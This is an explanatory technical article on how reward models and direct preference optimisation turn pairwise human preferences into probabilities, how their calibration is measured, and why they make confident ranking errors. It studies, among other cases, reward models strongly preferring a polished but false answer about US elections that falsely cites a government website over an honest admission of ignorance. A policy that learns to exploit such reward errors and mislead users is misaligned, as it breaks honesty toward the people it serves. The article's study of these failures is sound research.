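# Calibration of preference and reward models, and confident ranking errors in direct preference optimisation

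## How pairwise comparisons become scores and probabilities

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a language model's response a numerical score for how much people would like it. Older papers often call these models preference models. Developers usually train reward models on preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

The difference between two scores implies a probability that a person would choose one response over the other. A reward model is well calibrated when these probabilities match how often people make those choices. A confident ranking error occurs when the model gives a high probability to the wrong order of a pair. Such errors matter because developers train language models against the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, has no separate reward model but uses the same formula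 to turn comparisons into probabilities.

### From a rater's choice to a training example

Collecting comparisons is practical because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The book gives two sensible answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The first bluntly says that the user will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second, warmer answer calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests doing one quick practice run, picking the one or two points that people most need to remember, and then resting. Which is better depends largely on manner, and most people could choose in a few seconds, though few could write down a rule for choosing.

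*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected choices like this as data. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and saw two possible responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest one and could also indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. If a worker picks the warm answer, the training example consists of the prompt, the warm answer as the chosen response and the blunt answer as the rejected one.

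The example doesn't show whether the chosen response won narrowly or clearly, or whether another worker would have agreed. "Chosen" means only "better than the alternative". Lambert notes that both responses in a pair can be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

To get from these records to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that item A beats item B is A's share of the two strengths together:

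P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Reward models output scores that can be negative, so one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Chess players know the same curve from Elo ratings. Bai and colleagues convert between the two scales, and one unit of reward-model score comes to about 174 Elo points.

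*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the different motivations statisticians have found for this formula. The model developed around games, however, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats it as an open question why such a model should suit comparisons between responses. A chess player meets many opponents many times, whereas two responses to a prompt are typically compared once, by one rater. The formula also rules out cycles, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and Lambert lists such intransitive preferences among the ways real choices depart from the theory. Bradley-Terry is best treated as a convenient approximation whose probabilities need checking.

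The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which takes in a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number r(x, y). Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. In practice this means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The quantity inside the brackets is the score gap. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response is far ahead. The table uses natural logarithms.

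| Score gap | Probability that people choose the higher-scored response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each extra unit of score gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so the probabilities bunch together near 1. The first unit adds 23 percentage points, and the step from 4 to 5 adds about one.

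The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Suppose the warm answer scores 3.2 and the blunt one 2.2. The model gives the warm answer a 73% chance of being preferred, as it would if the scores were 103.2 and 102.2. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Training therefore determines the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, but not their overall level. By convention, developers often shift the scores so that they average zero.

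A reward model's score becomes a probability only after one subtracts the score of a second response to the same prompt and applies the logistic function to the difference. A score of 3.2 is therefore not a probability by itself, and a response that scores 3.2 is not necessarily better than one that scores 1.5 on another prompt. Lambert at one point loosely describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is of high quality.

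### Calibration, accuracy and two kinds of uncertainty

When a calibrated reward model assigns an 80% probability to people preferring one response over another, they do so about 80% of the time. Researchers cannot check this from a single pair with a single label, so they pool many pairs with similar predictions and compare the average prediction with the observed frequency.

Accuracy, unlike calibration, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, regardless of the size of the gap. Suppose two reward models order the same 1,000 pairs identically and get 700 right, but the first gives each of its rankings a probability of 70% and the second 98%. They are equally accurate, but the first is calibrated overall, while the second makes 300 errors where its probabilities imply 20. Multiplying the first model's scores by about 4.6 would produce the second model's probabilities,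 because it widens the gaps without changing the order. Calibration alone is not enough either, since a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

A prediction of 70% can be correct. If 100 people saw the two replies about the presentation, perhaps 70 would choose the warm one and 30 would find it cloying. Uncertainty that comes from this variation in people's choices is called aleatoric, and more training data would not remove it. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of labels, when chance agreement would be 50%. Some of that disagreement may be carelessness, but it still limits how confident any model of these labels should be.

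Most datasets don't show this variation. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe that the great majority either use one rater per pair or release only the aggregated verdict. A label looks the same whether it records one person's choice or a preference that everybody shares, and Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

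Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and better data can reduce it. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the writer admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other response is long and fluent, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. Their reward models strongly favoured the second response. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because people had written these responses, while the training data contained only text from language models. The scores should reflect greater uncertainty on such unfamiliar text, but the gap between them was large.

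The Bradley-Terry probability does not distinguish disagreement among raters from the model's own uncertainty. A score gap near zero may mean that raters are evenly split or that the model has learned too little to predict their preference. A large gap may mean that raters nearly all agree or that the model has extrapolated incorrectly.

### From scores to a policy, with and without a reward model

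Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using the scores. Developers fine-tune a language model to answer prompts, train a reward model on preference pairs, and then let the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, generate responses while an algorithm adjusts it towards those with high scores. Left to itself, this process would drive the policy towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally a fixed copy of the policy's starting point. The policy π should maximise

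average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when policy and reference model agree completely. The coefficient β sets the price of departure: a high β keeps the policy near the reference model, and a low β lets the reward dominate.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can turn this problem around. For any given reward, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

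π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as −β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt, plus a term that does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

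The formula is awkward to use directly, because computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

and the last term depends only on the prompt. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes no Bradley-Terry probability, so Z(x) cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. What remains contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π_opt and applying the usual logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

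−log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. Their difference, the implicit margin, serves as the score gap. The policy is therefore its own reward model, and DPO needs neither a separate reward network nor sampling during training.

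At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference model, so every implicit margin is zero and each chosen response has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, an implicit margin of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%, requires the policy to raise the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by a factor of e^10, or roughly 22,000. Small changes at each token (a word or piece of a word) can add up to a factor this large, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

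The margin measures change from the reference model, so it can be positive while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Partly for this reason, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF share an objective only when the reference model does not favour rejected responses too strongly.

### Why confidence makes a wrong ranking worse

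Suppose a reward model ranks the blunt answer above the warm one, contrary to the label. If the model gives the blunt answer a 52% probability of being preferred, a score gap of 0.08, the loss is 0.73, barely above the 0.69 of a tie. If it gives 98%, a gap of 4, the loss is 4.02, about the same as the total loss from 220 pairs that the model ranks correctly with the same confidence.

The effect on the next training step grows more slowly. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gives to the order opposite to the label, so the pull on the scores is 0.98 in one case and 0.52 in the other. A strong pull helps if the label is right, but it moves the model away from what most people would choose if the worker clicked on the wrong answer or has unusual taste.

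The difference is far larger for a policy trained on the scores. In Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy, the odds of the first response over the second are the reference model's odds times (α / (1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the true share of raters who choose the first. With a learned reward, the reward model's probability replaces α. If the reference model is equally likely to give the blunt and the warm answer, and β is 0.1, a mistaken 52% in favour of the blunt answer makes it 2.2 times as likely as the warm one. A mistaken 98% makes it about 8 × 10^16 times as likely, so the policy almost never gives the warm answer. With β at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factors are 1.2 and 2,401.

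Actual training stops well before this optimum, so the figures describe the policy that would maximise the objective rather than the one training produces. But the optimiser receives only the score, so a mistaken gap of 4 changes the policy as much as a gap of 4 that nearly every rater would endorse.

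## How well reward models' probabilities match human choices

Policy training uses every score gap without correcting it, so it is important that the gaps correspond to the right probabilities. Researchers test this on preference pairs held out from the reward model's training. The calculation is simple, but a peculiarity of pairs makes it easy to get wrong, and even careful studies report very different results.

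### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a reward model ranks 100 new pairs of responses. In 60 pairs, it gives the higher-scoring response a 90% probability of being preferred, and people prefer that response in 48. In the other 40, it gives the higher-scoring response a 60% probability, and people prefer that response in 24. The model ranks 72 of the 100 pairs as people do, so its accuracy is 72%.

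A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, with one point for each bin, or group of similar predictions. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The 60% group is on the diagonal, because 24 out of 40 is 60%. The 90% group is below it, at 80%, so the model is overconfident there. A point above the diagonal would mean that the model is underconfident, because people agree with it more often than it predicts.

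Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, one takes the distance between the average prediction and the observed frequency, weights it by the bin's share of the pairs, and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) · |observed frequency − average prediction|

In the example this gives 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06, so the predictions differ from the observed frequencies by six percentage points on average.

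A calibrated model would still get about 6 of the 60 confident rankings wrong. This model gets 12 wrong, and one cannot tell the expected errors from the excess ones by looking at individual pairs. Confident ranking errors are therefore not evidence of miscalibration until one knows how many equally confident rankings were right.

The overconfidence in the example is probably real, because a calibrated model would make 12 or more errors among 60 such pairs only about 1.5% of the time. But random deviations in either direction count as error in ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.04 with groups this small, compared with less than 0.01 with 3,000 pairs split in the same way. An ECE of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration on 100 pairs, but much stronger evidence on several thousand.

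### When the chosen response always comes first

Preference datasets normally store the chosen response before the rejected one. If a calibration test keeps this order and uses the predicted probability that the first response wins, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, because the first response is always the chosen one. Only a model that predicts 100% for every pair would then look calibrated.

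In the example, the 12 errors made at 90% turn into predictions of 10% for the chosen response, and the 16 errors made at 60% turn into predictions of 40%. The calculation becomes

0.48 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35

instead of 0.06. The result is simply one minus the average probability of the chosen response, so it mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose the model kept all its rankings but raised the probability of each to 98%. The faulty figure would fall from 0.35 to 0.29, an apparent improvement, while the true ECE would rise from 0.06 to 0.26.

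Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, describe this problem and two ways round it. One can score the response that the model favours and record whether people agreed, as in the example above, in which case predictions run only from 50% to 100%. Or one can enter each pair twice, once in each order, with the outcome 1 when the chosen response comes first and 0 when it comes second. The example then has 200 rows:

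| Predicted probability that the first response wins | Rows | Rows in which it won | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The diagram now covers the whole range, and its left half mirrors its right half. An overconfident model produces points below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. The ECE is 0.06 with either method.

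The mirrored rows add no information, so the 200 rows carry the statistical weight of 100 pairs. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), which uses both orders to test language models as judges of responses, keeps the two copies of a pair in the same part of the data so that a correction can't be fitted on one copy and tested on the other. Mirroring also makes the middle bin appear perfectly calibrated whenever the number of equally wide bins is odd. That bin straddles 50%, and the mirrored rows in it average 50% for both prediction and outcome, whatever the model predicted.

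*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which concerns rewards for control tasks, still stores pairs in a fixed order. The preferred item always comes second, so every label is 1, and the reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Such a diagram is sound if it plots the probability of the item the model favours, but if it plots the probability of the second item, the most certain model will tend to look best.

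### Scores that need no bins

Two other measures need no bins and don't depend on the order in which the responses are listed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The log loss is the training loss computed on new pairs, which is the average of −log of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Swapping the two responses changes a predicted probability p to 1 − p and flips the outcome, so both scores stay the same.

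Both are strictly proper, which means that the expected score is best when the prediction equals the true probability and at no other value. For the Brier score this takes one line to show. If people choose a response with probability q and the model predicts p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the squared error of the prediction, which is zero only when p equals q. The second reflects the variation in people's choices, which no model can remove. So even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero, as noted in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models for reasoning steps. On pairs that split raters evenly, the best possible score is 0.25.

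The next table compares four models that rank the 100 pairs identically, with 72 right, and differ only in their confidence.

| Probability for the favoured response | ECE | Faulty ECE (chosen response always first) | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 pairs, 60% on 40 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| 80% on the same 60 pairs, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.192 | 0.569 |
| 72% on every pair | 0 | 0.40 | 0.202 | 0.593 |
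| 98% on every pair | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.269 | 1.110 |

The faulty method reverses the order and ranks the worst-calibrated model first. When computed correctly, ECE is zero for two of the models, although only one of them, the model that predicts 80% and 60%, distinguishes clear pairs from close ones. The Brier score and the log loss both give that model the better score.

The original model, however, does slightly better than the one that predicts 72% throughout on the Brier score and slightly worse on log loss, because a wrong ranking at 90% adds 2.30 to the total log loss, compared with 1.27 for one at 72%. Someone mainly worried about confident ranking errors therefore has reason to look at the log loss. On both scores, the model that predicts 98% for every pair does worse than predicting 50% throughout, which would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693.

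*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) includes data from 174 reward models on the public test set RewardBench 2. It uses log loss and Brier score as its main measures, on the grounds that they measure calibration directly. Both also measure how well a model separates clear pairs from close ones, so a better log loss does not always mean better calibration. Reporting them with ECE and accuracy shows whether calibration or separation has changed.

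### Calibration curves from 2022

Bai and colleagues ran an early check of this kind on Anthropic's reward models, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They plotted accuracy against the gap between the higher and lower scores in each pair of responses, alongside the Bradley-Terry curve that a calibrated model should follow. The plot avoids the ordering problem because accuracy here is how often people preferred the response that the model scored higher.

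Models trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident: at a given score gap, crowdworkers agreed with them somewhat more often than the formula predicts. Bai and colleagues concluded that the scores were suitable as rewards. If a policy's responses reliably scored one unit higher than a reference model's, people like the crowdworkers should prefer them about 73% of the time.

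They made this conditional on the scores staying within the range of the calibration study and the responses resembling the training data. Their election example shows that good average calibration on familiar pairs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that it fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and their scores lie close together. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be less accurate when scores are close, because a smaller gap implies a higher chance of error. The fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself establish miscalibration, which would require comparing the accuracy on high-scoring pairs with the probabilities the model gave them. Bai and colleagues do describe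 their models as less calibrated at higher scores, and policy training moves responses into this range.

### Why wrong labels can lower the calibration error

Shen and colleagues tested how mislabelled training data affects reward models. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They reported that performance held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

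Their own figures are a little less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model, and most combinations stayed above 90%. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that started at 70% and kept 79% of that, or about 55%, would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

The predicted probabilities changed far more than the rankings, moving towards 50% as the share of flipped labels grew. The arithmetic of random flips explains why. If people prefer a response with probability q, and a share f of the labels is flipped, then the labels favour that response with probability

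q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = ½ + (1 − 2f)(q − ½)

When 30% of labels are flipped (f = 0.3), a unanimous preference appears as 70% and a 90% preference as 66%. As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the majority of labels still favours the same response. A model that fits these labels can therefore rank responses correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-generated preferences, and tested on the original RewardBench, the ECE fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 with 30% of training labels flipped. This is surprising because a model that matched the noisy labels exactly should be underconfident about clean ones. The most likely explanation is that training without noise had produced reward gaps too large for RewardBench, and the noise happened to shrink them towards the right size without teaching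 the model anything about the pairs. With 50% of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues found that nearly all predictions collapsed to about 50%, which gives a very low ECE but a useless reward model.

Shen and colleagues also found that probabilities moved towards 50% sooner in models trained on Anthropic's data or on votes from a public chatbot arena than in models trained on the two other datasets. They suggest that Anthropic's labels may have contained more noise to begin with.

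### From pairs to longer rankings

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, and good calibration on pairs does not guarantee good calibration for that task. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for each case. Pairwise calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies when two items are compared. Top-k calibration requires this match for the items in the first k places, so top-1 calibration concerns only which item comes first. Full-ranking calibration requires it for the complete order.

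Thies and colleagues prove that a model with full-ranking calibration also has pairwise and top-k calibration, but that the reverse does not hold. In one of their examples, people rank three items and produce each of the six possible orders equally often. A model gives the orders 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 a probability of 1/3 each, and the other four orders 1/12 each. It correctly gives each item a 1/2 probability of beating any other, but it gives item 2 only a 1/6 probability of coming first, when the true figure is 1/3.

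A reward model with one score per response could not produce this set of predictions. The Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several responses, sets the probability that response i is best to its share of the total strength, e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j). Even odds in every pair would force all the scores to be equal. But Thies and colleagues show that pairwise calibration does not guarantee full-ranking calibration, even for Plackett-Luce models.

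Their experiments on small datasets, which contained rankings of 15 films and of six German political parties, suggest that giving each item a single score can worsen calibration. A method that learned a separate predictor for each pair of items was the best calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when they converted its probabilities into one strength per item. Reward models also place preferences on a single scale, which the real preferences in these datasets evidently did not fit.

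The ECE stops being informative for longer rankings. Fifteen films have more than a trillion possible orders, so every predicted probability is close to zero, and so is every absolute error. Thies and colleagues advise starting with pairs. If the ECE is high for pairs, above 0.1 for example, the model is not calibrated for longer rankings either.

They also measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models listed on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt comes with four responses, and in the categories they used, one is correct. They converted the four scores into probabilities of being the best response, pooled the predictions for all four positions, and sorted them into ten bins. (The formula in their appendix uses the scores r instead of their exponentials. Scores can be negative, so r there presumably stands for the strength, which is the exponential of the score.) This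 measures only top-1 calibration, which does not imply pairwise calibration.

These ECE values also aren't directly comparable with pairwise ones. Suppose a model assigns 98% to its top-ranked response out of four, spreads the remaining 2% evenly, and is right 70% of the time. The top response's probability is 28 points too high, but the other three, which make up three quarters of the predictions, are each about 9 points too low. The pooled ECE is therefore 0.14, while the same confidence and accuracy on pairs would give 0.28.

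Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The models' ranking by ECE correlated most strongly with their overall leaderboard score, but the correlation was imperfect, which Thies and colleagues read as a sign that calibration captures a separate aspect of quality. Part of the correlation may arise because reward models trained in similar ways are about equally confident, which would make those with more errors more overconfident.

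The link was strongest for the categories Safety and Focus (which tests whether a model notices off-topic responses) and weakest for Math and for precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that responses can be more or less safe or relevant, and a score gap can reflect how much they differ. In mathematics, they suggest, a small slip makes the whole answer wrong, even when it looks almost as good as a correct one. They did not test this explanation.

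### Why studies disagree

Other recent figures vary a good deal. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench for several designs, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives values between 0.05 and 0.27 on the same benchmark. Much of the variation arises because researchers compare different things.

Some studies adjust the probabilities before measuring their calibration. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations. They report an ECE of 0.028 on the benchmark RM-Bench, against 0.088 for ArmoRM, an older reward model. WildReward's scores are expected ratings between 1 and 4, so the gap between two scores does not translate directly into a probability. To convert gaps into probabilities, they fitted a logistic curve to half of the test pairs and measured the ECE on the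 other half. A low ECE after such a fit is weak evidence that the gaps are informative, because a model with uninformative gaps could also achieve one by predicting its average accuracy for every pair. Stronger evidence is that accuracy was 87% on the roughly half of pairs with a gap above 0.2, compared with 77–78% overall, which shows that larger gaps did mark more reliable rankings.

Fitting makes a large difference to the calibration of language models used as judges. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compares the score gaps of eight such judges with human votes, after fitting one scaling factor. Seven of the eight have an ECE between 0.027 and 0.058, and the eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, is overconfident at 0.10. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a judge's unadjusted probabilities on 490 pairs. How overconfident the judge looked depended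 on how the probability was obtained. When the probability it assigned to the verdict "A" averaged 98%, response A won only 61% of the time. When the prompt asked for an explicit probability and the answers averaged 88%, response A won 76% of the time.

The choice of test pairs matters at least as much. Bai and colleagues tested on comparisons from the same source as the training data and found good calibration, whereas Shen and colleagues trained on one dataset, tested on another and found an ECE of 0.183. Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is 94% accurate on RewardBench, 64% on a set of human preferences, and 42% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and length are misleading. Unless the gaps between its reward scores are much smaller on the harder sets, no single conversion from gaps to probabilities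 can be calibrated on all three.

The choice of bins also affects the reported error, though less. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin, while narrow bins contain few pairs and give noisy estimates. Some reported averages also differ from the standard ECE, which weights bins by size. The 490-pair study reports an average error of 0.27 for the judge's raw probabilities, but it weights its five bins equally. Most of the predictions are in the two outer bins, which have errors of 0.29 and 0.37, so a weighted average would probably be higher.

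Papers occasionally use "calibrated" in a different sense. *InfAlign* (2024) describes reward models as typically miscalibrated after comparing the scores of 100 responses to a prompt with their ranks among those responses. In this sense, a model is calibrated if a response that beats 80% of the others scores 0.8. The comparison does not test whether people prefer one response to another as often as the model predicts.

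#### Correct answers and the share of people who agree

Many benchmark labels do not record human choices. In RewardBench 2, for example, the label for a mathematical problem marks the correct response, however many people would have picked it. Suppose 60% of people prefer a fluent wrong solution to a clumsy right one. A reward model that gives the wrong solution a 60% chance of being preferred predicts human choices perfectly, but its ranking counts as an error on the benchmark. A model that gives a correct proof a 99% chance may be well calibrated on the benchmark but far too confident about what people would choose. A high ECE on such a test can mean that the model predicts preferences badly, or that it predicts them well and people often prefer wrong answers.

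Where the labels do come from people, the number of people who judged each pair matters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the true preference probability as the average over the population of raters. When each rater has a fixed opinion, this is the share who prefer a given response. An estimate from m randomly drawn raters has variance q(1 − q)/m, where q is the true share. With five raters and a true share of 70%, the typical error is about 20 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 84 raters.

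Average calibration over many pairs can be checked with the choice of one randomly drawn rater per pair. The deviations average out within a bin, so the observed frequency approaches the average share of raters who agree. Majority votes exaggerate the preference. When 70% of people prefer a response, it wins a majority among three raters 78% of the time and among five raters 84% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 70% for individual people will therefore look underconfident against majority labels, and a model calibrated to majority labels will be overconfident about individuals.

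*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with an ordinary classifier. In one group of its artificial examples, 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the same. Rescaling the classifier's confidence to fit the majority labels reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased its ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. On real datasets, a correction fitted to one randomly drawn annotation per example did as well as one fitted to the full distribution, so the miscalibration comes from majority voting and not from a shortage of annotations. Reward models trained and tested on aggregated verdicts can have the same problem.

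In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of the disagreements came from vague prompts or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, and comparatively few came from carelessness.

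Zhang and colleagues then measured how decisively reward models ranked such pairs. Where the raters agreed on a preference, the Skywork model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84%. Where most raters had called the pair a tie, it still gave 76%. For a smaller model they trained on MultiPref's majority labels, the figures were 79% and 66%. Training on every individual label instead made that model less confident everywhere, with figures of 67% and 58%. On pairs that divided the raters, the models were about as decisive as on pairs where the raters agreed.

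A reward model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still give inaccurate probabilities for individual pairs. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the same response in each of half the pairs, 55% do in each of the other half, and the model always gives the majority's choice a probability of 75%. Its ECE against randomly drawn raters is zero because they pick the majority's choice 75% of the time on average. Yet the model is 20 points underconfident about each clear pair and 20 points overconfident about each contested one.

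## Why reward models rank some pairs wrongly with high confidence

A reward model can match people's choices well on average and still make individual errors with high confidence. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons meant to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Overall accuracy was 86%, whereas people had averaged 75% in another group's test, but the largest model gave a high probability to the wrong order in three pairs.

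In each of the three pairs, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough and well written but subtly wrong or misleading. The worst case was the question about US presidential elections. The worse response opens by claiming to have found its information on a government website. It misstates the number of electors, says that a candidate needs at least 250 of them, "which is nearly all electors", and blames this for political gridlock.

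Bai and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar, human-written text misled the reward models. This can explain why the score was unreliable, but not why the error favoured the polished answer, because people had also written the honest reply. The training labels may have contributed. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken links. If many of them would also have chosen the false account of the election, the reward model correctly predicted human choices, and the error was in those choices.

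### One label per pair

When a pair has only one rater's label, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, so the label sets no upper limit on the gap. Suppose a rater preferred the warm answer about the presentation. Widening the gap in its favour from 4 to 5 lowers the loss from 0.018 to 0.007. If five raters had judged the pair and four had chosen the warm answer, the total loss would be lowest at a gap of log 4, or about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% probability that a rater prefers the warm answer. Widening the gap further would raise the loss on the dissenting label by more than it lowered the loss on the other four.

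Once a reward model orders every training pair as the labels do, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on each of those pairs. It also doubles the score gaps on new pairs, including those the model ranks wrongly. If the model gave the wrong response a 73% chance of being preferred, that rises to 88% after one doubling and 98% after two. DPO's implicit reward margins can grow without limit in the same way.

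Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, point out that the loss may have no minimum, so they add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to ensure that it does. For one pair with one label, the score gap that minimises the penalised loss gives the preferred response a probability of 89% when λ is 0.1 and 98% when λ is 0.01. This difference in confidence comes entirely from the developer's choice of λ.

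Reward gaps also stay finite in practice for other reasons. Bai and colleagues typically used each pair only once in training, which left little opportunity to memorise labels. Large datasets also contain similar pairs with opposite labels, and a model that cannot tell these pairs apart does best by predicting how often each kind of response is preferred. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated even if no pair is labelled more than once. The risk of a confident error should be greatest for unusual pairs, where no similar example contradicts a mistaken or atypical label.

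Repeated judgments address the problem more directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines several annotations per comparison into a "soft" label between 0 and 1. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is about 1.1, and a wider gap raises it.

### Groups hidden in pooled labels

Even an accurate estimate of how many people choose a response can describe nobody in particular. Suppose that 60% of raters choose response A over response B with a probability of 95%, and the other 40% choose A with a probability of only 5%. The share of choices that go to A is

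0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

A reward model that predicts 59% is perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole, but its prediction is 36 points too low for the larger group and 54 points too high for the smaller one. The smaller group usually prefers the other response, so the model ranks the pair wrongly for that group.

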